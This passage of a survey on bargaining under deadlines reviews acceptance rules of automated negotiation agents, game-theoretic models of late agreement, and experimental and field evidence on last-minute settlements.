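In every search, the tool made the rule looser than the hand-chosen version, although it could have almost switched off the late loosening by setting T to 1. It moved T earlier, added slack, and usually chose the more lenient floor. Three of the values of T are so close to 0.9, the lowest the tool could choose, that an even earlier switch might have worked better.

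However, the tool changed the bidding strategy at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. All six searches produced bidding that conceded extremely late. In the fifth, the exponent e was about 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the Boulware tactic in the earlier examples. On a one-minute clock, that program had made almost none of its concession with one second left, and about a fifth with a tenth of a second left. Its offers hardly moved, so nearly all of its flexibility came from the acceptance rule. These results support loosening the rule late for a program whose offers otherwise hardly move, but give less reason to do so for one whose offers already come down in time.

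Renting and colleagues entered the program from the fifth search in a tournament with the 16 test opponents, all of which could accept offers. The program won, scoring 5.1% higher than the runner-up. The last column of the table below is mean utility divided by the agreement rate.

| Program | Mean utility | Agreement rate | Utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned program | 0.795 | 92% | 0.86 |
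| SimpleAgent | 0.756 | 80% | 0.94 |
| RandomDance | 0.737 | 100% | 0.74 |
| Boulware | 0.662 | 97% | 0.68 |
| Conceder | 0.577 | 96% | 0.60 |
| Hardliner | 0.496 | 50% | 1.00 |

The runner-up, SimpleAgent, made better deals than the winner but failed to reach agreement in a fifth of its negotiations. RandomDance almost always reached a deal, but on worse terms. The winner's agreement rate was also well short of 100%, even with its loose acceptance rule. A program that accepts enough offers to settle every negotiation may give away too much in the ones it would have settled anyway, so full agreement isn't the aim.

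### Other ways to loosen the rule

Some programs that learn when to accept require an offer to rank high among those received so far. In *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, the required rank is a linear function of time that the program learns. If an offer must rank first, it has to match or beat the best offer received before it.

The program in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) keeps the strict rule but allows for delay. When several parties negotiate, they may be able to agree on an existing offer this round but on the program's own proposal only in the next. The program therefore discounts each offer according to when everyone could accept it. If each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 5%, a planned offer worth 0.8 in the next round would count as 0.76, and the program would accept 0.77 now.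 An early version won the prize for the highest combined utility at the ninth ANAC competition. The rule accounts for the value lost by waiting, which the 2014 tests left out, but not for the chance that the other parties will refuse.

According to *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), designers of programs that negotiate cloud computing contracts describe the decision to accept an offer in less detail than any other step. Some of these programs lower their acceptance threshold as the deadline approaches, and a separate parameter controls how quickly it falls. One proposal is to infer the opponent's deadline from its concessions, which could matter if the two sides have different deadlines.

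### What competitions can show

In the 2010 competition, the top three programs used both time and utility to decide when to accept. The next three used only utility, and Agent Smith came last because of its coding error. This ranking is consistent with the idea that considering time helps, but it isn't conclusive because there were only seven programs and they also differed in how they bid.

Later competitions are even harder to interpret because they tested other skills. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* reports that programs in 2019 and 2020 had only partial information about the preferences of the person they represented. In 2021 and 2022, programs could learn from earlier negotiations and adapt to particular opponents. A program might win such a contest because it learns well from past negotiations, even if its acceptance rule is mediocre. ChargingBoul nearly won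 in 2022 with the plain strict rule.

### MiCRO, a strategy without a clock

MiCRO is a stronger challenge to the idea that a program must loosen its demands near the deadline, because neither its offers nor its acceptance rule depends on time.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested their three-party version of MiCRO in ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. They ran every possible group of three, including groups with several copies of the same program, and rotated the roles, for a total of 1,200 negotiations.

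| Program | Mean utility | Agreement rate | Utility per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% | 0.875 |
| AgreeableAgent (2018 winner) | 0.805 | 98.3% | 0.817 |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 0.796 | 89.6% | 0.881 |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 0.758 | 99.0% | 0.765 |

MiCRO had the highest mean utility, though Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues caution that its lead over AgreeableAgent may not be statistically significant. It made fewer deals than AgreeableAgent but got more from each. (The means are slightly higher than the other two columns imply, as they would be if a break-off was worth a little in some scenarios.)

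A program can therefore do well without tracking time, but MiCRO still concedes before the deadline. Its acceptance threshold falls each time its rules allow it to propose a worse deal, which happens when its opponents make new proposals. If they keep doing so and everyone replies quickly, MiCRO can work through hundreds of deals and reach an agreement long before the deadline. A special rule for the last 2% of the time would then rarely apply.

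The scenarios may also suit MiCRO, since they come from the kind of competition that de Jonge found too simple to be a good test. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues mention a later proof that MiCRO is optimal within a certain class of strategies under conditions typical of these competitions. De Jonge presents MiCRO as a benchmark and doesn't recommend it for practical use.

MiCRO's success also doesn't show that loosening its acceptance rule late would make it worse, because nobody in these tests tried it with a looser rule. About 7% of its negotiations ended without a deal, and accepting less at the end might have prevented some of those failures. That could help only when MiCRO was the one holding out, since all three parties have to agree.

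How well MiCRO does without a clock depends on which programs it negotiates with. If two of the three parties use it, the third does best by using it too. Three copies of MiCRO averaged 0.837 each, while AgreeableAgent averaged 0.717 against two copies and PonPoko only 0.615. But the two MiCROs facing PonPoko also did badly, averaging 0.631. Break-offs are a likely cause, because both programs are tough and neither had a more accommodating partner to concede first. If one of those MiCROs had switched to AgreeableAgent, it would have averaged 0.70.

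## What happens when both sides reason about the deadline

Most of the opponents in those tests had fixed habits. A more thoughtful opponent might realise that a program accepts less in the last 2% of the time, and save her least generous offers for then. The program's designer might expect this and change the rule, and so on. Game theorists deal with this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that are best replies to each other. They usually also require the plans to remain best replies at every later point in the talks, which rules out threats that a party wouldn't carry out.

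### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose the seller and buyer play the pie game that Fatima and colleagues use. Both know that the surplus is $30,000, which counts as a pie of size 1. They have three rounds to divide it, and each round of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. He proposes in the first and third rounds, and she proposes in the second.

If they reached the third round, he would keep the whole pie, since his offer is the last. In the second round, she would know he could get the whole pie one round later, which would be worth 0.9 of it to him then, so she would have to offer him 0.9 and keep 0.1. In the first round, he knows she can get 0.1 one round later, which is worth 0.09 to her now. He offers her 0.09 and keeps 0.91, and they agree at once on a price of $277,300.

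The buyer accepts 0.09 of the pie even though she would next propose 0.10 for herself. Under the strict rule she would refuse, but she would gain nothing by refusing, since 0.10 a round later is worth 0.09 now. The rule gives the right answer if she first discounts her planned proposal for the delay.

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. With one round left, the proposer keeps everything. With more rounds left, the proposer offers the other side 0.9 times what that side would keep as the next proposer, and keeps the rest.

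| Rounds left | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Responder would next ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | no further turn |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

When few rounds remain, the split depends almost entirely on who will make the last offer, but with fifty rounds this hardly matters because so little would be left to divide by then.

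If neither side loses anything by waiting, the last proposer gets the whole pie however many rounds there are, and the other side concedes it in the first round. The strict rule then holds exactly. A buyer who will not make the last offer would propose 0 for herself next time, so she accepts 0 now. Each side knows what the other will accept, so a planned offer is never rejected, and rejecting the current offer is worth exactly as much as the planned one.

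Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, point out that in the kind of game Stahl analysed in 1972, the deadline shapes every offer although the parties never reach it. Real negotiators often do reach it. This may be because people don't reason this far ahead, but in several models even fully rational parties agree late. Each model changes one of the assumptions above.

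### Deadlines that the other side cannot see

In Sandholm and Vulkan's model, both parties know the size of the surplus, but each has only a probability distribution for the other's deadline. Either can make or accept an offer at any moment. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the party facing it then concedes the whole surplus. If the buyer must find a home by Friday and the seller can wait until spring, the house sells on Friday for the most she will pay, $280,000, even though the seller didn't know her deadline.

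Neither side would propose an even split, though this may seem odd. Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 100 days, and delay does not reduce the value of a deal. A party whose deadline is on day 70 has a 70% chance of outlasting the other, so it can expect 70% of the surplus, on average, by waiting. Only a party whose deadline falls before day 50 would prefer an even split.

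If the buyer proposes an even split on the first day, the seller can therefore conclude that her deadline falls before day 50. He will probably outlast her unless his own deadline falls before day 25, so he accepts only in that case. But she can work this out too. Her proposal matters only if he accepts it, which would mean his deadline is before day 25. She would do better to outwait such a seller unless her own deadline comes before about day 12. Her proposal is then evidence of an even earlier deadline, which makes him still less willing to accept. If both sides keep reasoning this way, neither will propose the split or accept it. The same is true of any other division that leaves both sides something.

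In the optimal stopping model, the seller could set his threshold before a bid arrived. When both sides reason about the deadline, receiving a bid makes rejecting it more valuable, because only a buyer in a hurry would make that bid.

If the two deadlines come from the same distribution, the seller is equally likely to get the whole $30,000 or nothing. He might much prefer a certain $15,000 to this gamble, but he can't get it by asking for it. His attitude to risk can therefore be irrelevant to what he receives.

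Sandholm and Vulkan's result depends on the assumption that negotiators make moderate offers only when they are short of time. If some buyers propose even splits out of habit or a sense of fairness, such an offer is much weaker evidence that the buyer is short of time, and the seller has more reason to accept it.

Larson and Sandholm, in *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, find a similar delay when the parties are still working out what a deal would be worth. In their example, two delivery companies could save mileage by pooling their routes, but finding good routes takes a lot of computing. Each company divides its computing time between its own problem and the joint one, and neither can see what the other has computed. In equilibrium, both compute without making offers until the first deadline, when one makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Waiting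 gives both companies time to find better routes, and an earlier offer could reveal what the company making it had found.

### Offers that may arrive too late

Ma and Manove explain late agreement without assuming hidden information. Both parties know the surplus and the deadline, and the party whose turn it is can delay its offer. The only uncertainty is how long an offer will take to arrive.

In a simplified version of such a game, an offer takes between 0 and 10 seconds to arrive, with every delay equally likely. An acceptance takes effect at once, and a deal is worth the same at any time before the deadline. Let q be the chance that an offer sent now arrives in time, so that q is 0.5 with 5 seconds left. Let V be the share that the party whose turn it is can expect.

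The sender wants to make an offer that the other party will accept whenever it arrives. The most the other party could insist on is V, because even if the offer arrived instantly, she would only be in the position that the sender is in now. So the sender offers V, keeps 1 − V, and gets it if the message arrives:

V = q(1 − V), which gives V = q / (1 + q)

With 5 seconds left, V is 1/3. The sender offers 1/3 and asks to keep 2/3, and the message has an even chance of getting through.

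This holds for about the last 7.5 seconds. With more time left, an offer that the other party would accept no matter how early it arrived concedes too much. The sender does better to offer 0.43, which the other party accepts only if it arrives with less than about 7.5 seconds left. The table compares what a party should accept at each point with what it would ask for next.

| Seconds left | Share in planned offer | Value of rejecting |
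|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

As time runs out, a party should ask for more, because the opponent will have even less time to reply, and accept less, because its own offer will probably arrive too late. The strict rule therefore performs worst in the last seconds. With 2 seconds left, a party following the rule refuses 0.8 to ask for 0.83, even though its message has a one-in-five chance of arriving in time.

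Working further back from the deadline shows that the party whose turn it is should wait until exactly 10 seconds remain before making an offer. If it made an offer earlier, the other party could refuse and then wait for that moment itself. By waiting, the first party can expect 0.52 of the surplus, which leaves the other party 0.44. The other party refuses about a quarter of first offers, and about 3.5% of negotiations miss the deadline.

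In Ma and Manove's equilibrium, too, the players stall early on, then make and reject offers, and agree late if at all. The expected division is close to even. Both players could avoid the risk of missing the deadline by agreeing a little earlier, but the player whose turn it is would have to give up the advantage of waiting.

Faster communication doesn't solve this problem. If messages took at most a hundredth of a second, the parties in the simplified game would wait until the last hundredth of a second and miss the deadline just as often.

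### Refusals that rule out worse offers

In *Deadline effects and inefficient delay in bargaining with endogenous commitment*, Fershtman and Seidmann (1993) assume that a party that refuses an offer can never later accept a worse one. For example, a union leader who turned down a 4% rise in March could hardly accept 3% in June. They show that parties who are patient enough reach no agreement until the last round.

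*Commitment and choice of partner in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2002) analyses a case in which this constraint applies only to the seller. The buyer makes every offer until the last round, when a coin toss decides who makes the offer. Suppose again that each round of delay multiplies the surplus by 0.9.

Let z be the best offer the seller has refused, as a share of the surplus. In the last round, a fair coin toss decides who makes the offer. If the seller wins the toss, he demands the whole surplus and gets it. If the buyer wins, she has to offer him z, because he can't accept less than he has already refused. His expected share in the last round is therefore (1 + z)/2, which is 0.5 if he has refused nothing of value.

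One round earlier, she considers offering him half. By refusing, he would raise his guaranteed minimum to 0.5 and his expected share to 0.75, which is worth 0.675 now, so he refuses. In general, he accepts an offer of x only if

x ≥ 0.9 × (1 + x)/2, or x ≥ 0.82

The buyer would be left with 0.18. She can expect 0.45 if she instead offers him nothing and waits for the toss, so she waits.

Without the constraint, he would accept 0.45 one round before the end and she would keep 0.55. The constraint lowers her payoff by 0.10 without raising his, because he expects 0.45 either way. She stops making serious offers because each one would now require her to give up more. She would settle a round early only if delay reduced the surplus by more than about 24%.

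The seller's acceptance threshold can still fall in the last round, from 0.82 to 0 if he has refused nothing of value, but it can never fall below the best offer he has refused. A program that accepts only offers at least as good as the best it has received so far follows a similar rule, and it missed deals as a result in the tests by Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker.

Few commitments are as rigid as this, so Calabuig and colleagues also let the seller back down from one with a penalty. Suppose he has refused 0.6, and each 0.1 he comes down from it causes embarrassment as bad for him as losing 0.1. If the buyer wins the toss, she can offer him 0.3. The embarrassment of accepting would cancel out the 0.3, leaving him no better or worse off than if he refused. His earlier refusal has therefore gained him nothing, and the reason for delay disappears. But he must be able to come down that far. If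 he could never go below 0.5, for example, she would have to offer 0.5, and he would gain from having refused 0.6. With this penalty, the delay disappears if he can come down by at least half of the amount he refused.

A second buyer who values the house somewhat less than the first can also end the delay. She knows she will get nothing in the last round, so she has a strong reason to make a serious offer now. If she values the house highly enough, the seller reaches an immediate agreement at a higher price than he could get from the first buyer alone. But in this case a seller who can never back down may do worse than one who can back down a little, because he has to demand more than the second buyer can pay.

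The deadline may also come as a surprise, as when a government loses patience with a labour dispute and allows one more offer. *Bargaining with Commitment Under an Uncertain Deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2006) models this as something that happens with some probability after each refusal. Here both sides face the constraint on accepting worse offers. For any number of rounds, sides that are patient enough will hold out that long unless the deadline arrives first. They lose little by waiting because the deadline still leaves them a last chance to agree, unlike a random deadline that simply ends the talks.

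A party might even hide the deadline from its own representative. In the same paper, Calabuig and colleagues quote advice from Sandholm and Vulkan that a user should give a negotiating program a discount function instead of a deadline, because a deadline weakens the program's position. The advice is risky if the deadline is real, since a program whose discount function values a Saturday deal only slightly less than a Friday deal may let a Friday deadline pass.

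### A buyer whose limit is hidden

In most of the models so far, both parties know how much there is to divide. Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, study a case in which one party doesn't. They find that when a party can't commit to holding firm, trade takes place smoothly before the deadline, with a burst right at the deadline.

Suppose a seller names all the prices and doesn't know what the buyer would pay. By the time he names his last price, he has ruled out every value above k and thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to k. A last price of p then earns him p(k − p)/k on average, which is largest when p = k/2, as it was for Lazear's department store. At that price, the buyer is as likely to accept as to go without a deal.

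Lazear's customers bought as soon as the price was below their value, but a buyer who foresees a price cut may wait for it. Suppose that the seller can set one price now and another at the deadline, and that both sides value a gain at the deadline 10% less than the same gain now. If a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the seller's best prices are 0.465 now and 0.423 at the deadline. A buyer whose value is 0.846 does equally well either way, because she gains 0.381 by buying now, and waiting would gain her 0.423 at the deadline, which is worth 0.381 now. Buyers with higher values buy now, while the rest wait for the lower price.

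The seller would like to start much higher, but the buyer wouldn't believe him if he said the price would stay there. The table shows what happens when he can revise his price more often while the total cost of waiting stays at 10%.

| Seller's prices | First price | Last price | Buy before the deadline | Buy at the deadline | Never buy | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the deadline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.225 |
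| Two | 0.47 | 0.42 | 15% | 42% | 42% | 0.233 |
| Changing continuously | 0.45 | 0.40 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.225 |

When the price can change continuously, it falls gradually from 0.45 to 0.40, and a fifth of buyers accept along the way. Another two fifths wait because the price is still falling, then accept at the deadline, when it can fall no further.

Being able to keep lowering his price earns the seller no more than naming a single price at the deadline, because the buyer has a reason to wait for the next concession. If the seller could commit at the start to a single price of 0.50, he would earn 0.25.

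Fuchs and Skrzypacz also find that worse disagreement payoffs lead to more trade, and to a larger share of it at the deadline. The last step shows part of the reason. Suppose that if the two sides miss the deadline, each still gets a quarter of the deal's value, perhaps through later talks. A buyer then accepts the last price only if it is at most three quarters of her value, since otherwise she would rather wait for her quarter. The seller also has less to lose if she refuses. His best last price is 0.45k, and 40% of the remaining buyers accept it. If each side would still get 40% of the value, he again asks for 0.45k, but only 25% accept. Litigants who can still settle during the trial therefore have less reason to settle just before it than a buyer and seller who will never meet again have to agree by their deadline.

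### Other reasons to wait

A party may wait because it overestimates its bargaining power at the deadline. Damiano and colleagues describe a model by Yildiz (2004) in which both sides do this. Suppose each thinks it has an 80% chance of making the last offer and taking everything. Even if delay reduces the deal's value by 10%, each expects 72% of the original value from waiting. No split can give both that much, so they hold out until shortly before the deadline. Yildiz finds that the delay disappears when nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come, which is the opposite of what happens when refusals rule out worse offers.

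A party can also benefit from looking stubborn. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, Fanning (2016) assumes that each party has some chance of being obstinate. Reasonable parties then imitate obstinate ones and risk missing a deadline whose timing is uncertain, so many deals are made just before it. When the chance of real obstinacy is tiny and obstinate parties never change their demands, the division approaches the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, however impatient either of them is. If both value each dollar equally, the house sells for $265,000, halfway between their limits.

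Losing track of the round can also be an advantage. In the revised version of *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2025) finds more than one equilibrium when negotiators do so. Suppose there are two rounds without discounting, and the proposer offers the receiver either a quarter of the pie or half. In one equilibrium the receiver always accepts a quarter, but in another the proposer always offers half because he expects her to refuse anything less.

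In a third equilibrium, both sides act partly at random. The proposer opens with a quarter, and the receiver accepts a quarter two thirds of the time, whichever round it is. Offering a quarter in the last round therefore earns him 0.5 on average (two thirds of 0.75), the same as he keeps by offering half. If she refuses his first offer, he offers half 40% of the time in the last round, just often enough to make refusing worthwhile for her. About 7% of negotiations fail. A receiver who could count the rounds would always accept the last offer, so she would never get more than a quarter.

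Delay can be useful when the parties disagree about facts. In Damiano and colleagues' model, two people must choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Each knows whether his own candidate is strong, and gains a little personally if that candidate is hired. Suppose a strong candidate is worth 4 more to both people than a weak one, and the personal gain is 1. Someone with a weak candidate should give way unless he is more than 75% sure that the other candidate is also weak.

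People with strong candidates never concede, so each day without a concession is evidence that the other candidate is strong. When the deadline gets close, people with weak candidates stop conceding for a while, because they might get their way by holding out a little longer. At the last moment, they concede if they think the other candidate is probably strong. If they still think he is probably weak, they hold out and a coin toss decides. Damiano and colleagues show that a longer deadline makes things worse in the first case, since it only postpones the concession, but helps in the second, because it gives the parties more time to learn from each other's refusals.

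In some models, the parties can influence the deadline. In *Bargaining with Endogenous Deadlines* (Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2001), the parties' choices affect both the deadline and the loss from missing it, and the result is always inefficient if they are very patient. In *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (Ozyurt, 2015), only one party can set a deadline, and the deal is efficient.

### Why the models give different advice

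The buyer's bid of $265,000 would give the seller half of the $30,000 surplus. Suppose both sides know this, time has nearly run out, and, in models with rounds, each round of delay costs 10%. The table shows whether the seller should accept the bid in each model where such a bid could occur.

| Model | When deals happen | Should the seller accept half? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | In the first round | Yes if no offers remain or only the buyer has one left; no if he makes the last offer |
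| Sandholm and Vulkan | At the earlier deadline | No, unless his own deadline has arrived |
| Ma and Manove, simplified | In the last seconds | Yes, with 9 seconds left or fewer |
| Fershtman and Seidmann, with only the seller constrained | In the last round | No with one round to go; yes in the last round, unless he has refused more |

When the seller names all the prices, the buyer makes the corresponding choice. If she expects a large enough price cut, she should refuse even a price she could afford. At the deadline, she should accept any price that leaves her better off than having no deal.

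The answers differ because a refusal leads to something different in each model. With backward induction, refusing delays agreement by one round, which discounts its value, and passes the turn to the other side. Under private deadlines, the seller refuses because the bid suggests that the buyer will soon have to concede everything. With unreliable timing, the seller's reply may never reach the buyer, so the value of rejecting falls quickly in the last seconds. When the seller can't accept anything worse than what he has refused, refusing a good bid improves his position in the next round. And when the buyer refuses a price, the seller infers that she places a low value on the good and lowers the price.

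A negotiator can't decide when to accept less based only on the time left. Two sellers may have the same bid and ten seconds to answer it. One may be right to accept because her connection is slow, while the other may be right to hold out because she has good reason to think the buyer will run out of time first.

The models' results are more alike for the very end of the negotiation. Once a negotiator knows that refusing means no deal, he should accept anything worth more than his reservation value, unless an earlier refusal prevents it. Before that point, the strict rule holds only in models where a planned offer is certain to succeed. In the simplified version of Ma and Manove's game, a party that followed the rule would refuse almost every offer in the last few seconds, even though both sides know everything except how long a message will take.

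## How people bargain against a deadline

Theorists can explain why two rational parties might agree only at the last moment, or miss a deadline they both knew about. People do both, in real disputes and in experiments. It is harder to tell whether those who concede at the end are right to do so.

### Contracts, lawsuits and salaries

Fuchs and Skrzypacz cite a sample of 5,002 US labour contract negotiations, of which 31% settled at the deadline. Lawsuits also tend to settle late. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a study by Williams (1983) of civil cases in Arizona, where 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

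Professional sport has similar deadlines. In American baseball and ice hockey, a player and his club can argue over his salary until an arbitrator decides it. Evidence in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021) suggests that agreements cluster soon after talks begin and again just before the deadline. American basketball, the setting of Nong and Huang's *Bargaining with a Deadline* (2026), has an October deadline for extending the contracts of certain young players. Hoops Rumors' *2025 NBA Rookie Scale Extension Recap* (2025) lists nine players who signed in time that year. At least six of them signed in the last week, according to Front Office Sports' *$20 Million Per Year Becoming New Baseline for NBA Role Players* (2025).

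Many parties wait until the end to settle, even though missing one of these deadlines seldom leaves them with nothing. A union and an employer can keep negotiating after the old contract expires, and a basketball player can look for a new contract the following summer.

Settlement dates alone don't explain why a case settles close to trial. A lawyer with forty cases may not open a file until the trial is close, and new evidence may turn up in the last month. A case that settles a week before trial could have involved a year of hard bargaining or a single phone call.

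### Free bargaining in the laboratory

In an experiment, everyone starts at the same time and has nothing else to do. In the founding study of this kind, by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), participants could make offers in any order until time ran out, and many agreements came very near the deadline. Changes to the game affected the terms of the deals much more than their timing. Gneezy and colleagues, who include one of the three original researchers, describe the clustering of agreements near the deadline as far more robust than other features of the outcome.

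People tend to settle in the last seconds whatever they are bargaining over, so we can infer little from a last-second agreement about how either bargainer valued the deal.

The clustering does weaken when waiting costs money. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005), in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, had people bargain over several periods, in some cases for a sum that shrank as they delayed. Participants agreed earlier when the sum shrank, and also when the two sides took turns proposing. Both conditions brought behavior closer to the immediate agreement that backward induction predicts in games like these, but did not fully produce it.

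### A game in which offers can only improve

Gneezy and colleagues wanted to know whether people delay on purpose, so they invented a variant of the ultimatum game in which the predicted split depends on the deadline. In the standard game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory, the proposer gets almost everything, with or without a deadline.

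In the reverse ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. The proposer makes an offer. If the responder rejects it, the proposer can either raise it by at least one token or end the game, in which case both get nothing. Each player must get at least one token in any deal, so the highest possible offer is 24.

Suppose there is no deadline and both players care only about money. A responder who rejects 24 gets nothing, because the proposer can't go any higher, so she accepts it. If she rejects anything less, the proposer raises his offer, because otherwise the game ends and he gets nothing. She can therefore reject every offer up to 23 and wait for 24, which leaves the proposer with one token.

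A deadline reverses this because the proposer can delay, like the players in Ma and Manove's model. If he stays silent until there is no time for a second offer, he can offer one token and keep 24.

Gneezy and colleagues ran the game with no deadline, with three minutes and with one minute. The participants, mostly students in Boston, each played 25 games, with a new partner chosen at random for each game. In two further versions, the proposer could abandon the first responder for good and start again with a second. The theory predicts nearly the same outcomes with two responders as with one.

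| Version | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.34 | 13% |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.48 | 20% |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.52 | 22% |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.60 | 1% |
| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.45 | under 1% |

With one responder, the deadline moved the average deal by two or three tokens, although the theory predicts a shift of 23. Most people stayed fairly close to an equal split with or without a deadline, as they do in the ordinary ultimatum game.

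The timing of agreements was closer to the theory. Without a deadline, 42% of agreements came within the first 40 seconds. With a three-minute deadline, 76% came in the last 20 seconds, and with a one-minute deadline, 88% came in the last 10. Pairs with three minutes took longer on average than pairs with no deadline, so they can't have settled late because they needed the time.

The proposers also caused most of the delay. The last offer came late, and the responder usually accepted it within a few seconds. If responders had been holding out, the gap between the final offer and its acceptance would have been longer. Even so, proposers made quite a few offers long before the deadline, and responders accepted some of them, neither of which should happen in equilibrium.

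### Who gained from the deadline

Gneezy and colleagues conclude that proposers used the deadline to their advantage. That is true of the deals they reached, but a proposer who waits until the last seconds also risks getting no deal. The next table therefore counts a failed game as zero. It uses the average accepted offers and the number of agreements for all 25 games and for the last five, when everyone had some experience.

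| One responder | Proposer's tokens per game | Responder's tokens per game | Proposer's, last five games | Responder's, last five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 10.2 | 11.7 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Three minutes | 10.8 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| One minute | 11.3 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Over all 25 games, proposers earned about one token more per game with a one-minute deadline than without a deadline, while responders earned over three fewer. By the last five games, proposers no longer earned more with the deadline, because failed games offset their larger share of each deal. Players without a deadline had learned to avoid almost all failures, with only one in 60 games. With one minute, 22% of games still failed, the same rate as over the whole experiment.

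Some of these failures were deliberate, because a proposer could end the game by pressing a button. In the one-minute version, far more of them happened because time ran out. Gneezy and colleagues don't blame either side for these timeouts, since the proposer may have offered too late, the responder may have refused too much, or one of them may have been slow with the mouse.

When a second responder was available, the proposer turned to her in 21% of games without a deadline and 39% of games with one, and almost every game ended in a deal. Proposers waited longer and offered less as they gained experience. In the last five games with a deadline, the average accepted offer was only 7.07 tokens, and every one of those games ended in a deal, so proposers lost none of what they gained by offering less. Delaying an offer evidently benefits the proposer most when the responder can be replaced.

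### Ninety seconds instead of ten minutes

The reverse ultimatum game gives only one side the right to make offers. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) let both sides send proposals and messages at any time, and varied the time limit.

The participants were students in Ankara who played heads of department dividing a salary budget. The company had previously given two thirds of the budget to the better performer and one third to the other. A general knowledge quiz decided who was the better performer, and the students then bargained over a new budget that was larger or smaller than the old one. Both sides had a reasonable argument, since the better performer could appeal to precedent and the other could say that times had changed and they should split the money equally. If they didn't agree before the deadline, both got nothing from the bargaining.

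| | Ten minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Gap between first proposals, as a share of the budget | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Better performer's average share of a deal | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Average time of agreement, as a share of the time allowed | 66% | 87% |

The short deadline multiplied the failure rate by seven. In an extra test with 45 seconds, 38% of pairs failed. Students with 90 seconds still exchanged five proposals on average, so they didn't simply run out of time to type.

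They also made similar opening offers however long they had. Better performers asked for 69% of the budget on average, and weaker performers proposed an equal split. Before the bargaining, Karagözoğlu and Kocher had asked everyone what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Even the weaker performers thought the better one should get about 58%, so by proposing an equal split they were asking for more than they considered fair. With ten minutes, they had time to move back from that opening.

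Concessions were also similar, but only pairs that reached a deal could be compared, because Karagözoğlu and Kocher measured a concession as the difference between a person's first proposal and what that person agreed to. The comparison therefore leaves out pairs who conceded too little to reach a deal, and there were many more of these with 90 seconds.

Equal splits became less likely under the short deadline, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the rise in failures. The difference was significant only at the 10% level before the researchers controlled for factors such as attitudes to risk. The two-thirds division did not become reliably more common. The average division hardly changed, though the students may have had less time to think of an alternative to the precedent in their instructions.

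### The last five seconds

The 90-second deadline mainly reduced the number of earlier deals. Only a third of the pairs with 90 seconds settled before the last five seconds, compared with two thirds of the pairs with ten minutes. Another 34% of the pairs with the short deadline and 29% of those with the long one settled in the last five seconds, which is not a significant difference. These percentages include the pairs that never reached a deal. If those pairs are left out, the deadline effect looks stronger in the 90-second version, where half of the deals came in the last five seconds, compared with 31% in the ten-minute version.

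Under the long deadline, 30 pairs still had no deal with five seconds left, and 26 of them reached one. Under the short deadline, 46 pairs had no deal at that point, and only 24 of them reached one.

Of the undecided pairs, 87% settled in the ten-minute version and 52% in the other. Both groups had the same amount of time left, so the time remaining can't alone explain the difference. A likely reason is that the pairs with ten minutes had exchanged more proposals and were closer to agreement by then, so the last concession was small.

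Each pair in this experiment bargained only once. Karagözoğlu and Kocher suggest that inexperienced people may underestimate how long it takes to agree. If so, practice would reduce failures to agree. The last games of the reverse ultimatum experiment give some support for this idea with longer deadlines, but none with the one-minute deadline.

### Whether pressure makes people give way

Psychologists have studied time pressure in negotiation for longer than economists have, and their results are more encouraging. Karagözoğlu and Kocher summarize a meta-analysis by Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998). In most of the experiments it covered, people under greater time pressure conceded and cooperated more, though the effect depended on the incentives and the number of issues to settle. An earlier meta-analysis by Druckman (1994) reached a similar conclusion.

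More concessions don't always lead to more deals. Carnevale and Lawler (1986) and Mosterd and Rutte (2000) found that time pressure made agreement less frequent when the two sides could exchange offers. Karagözoğlu and Kocher also point out that many psychological studies didn't pay participants a meaningful amount. Participants with nothing at stake can easily concede quickly, and they may also do so because they think the experimenter wants them to.

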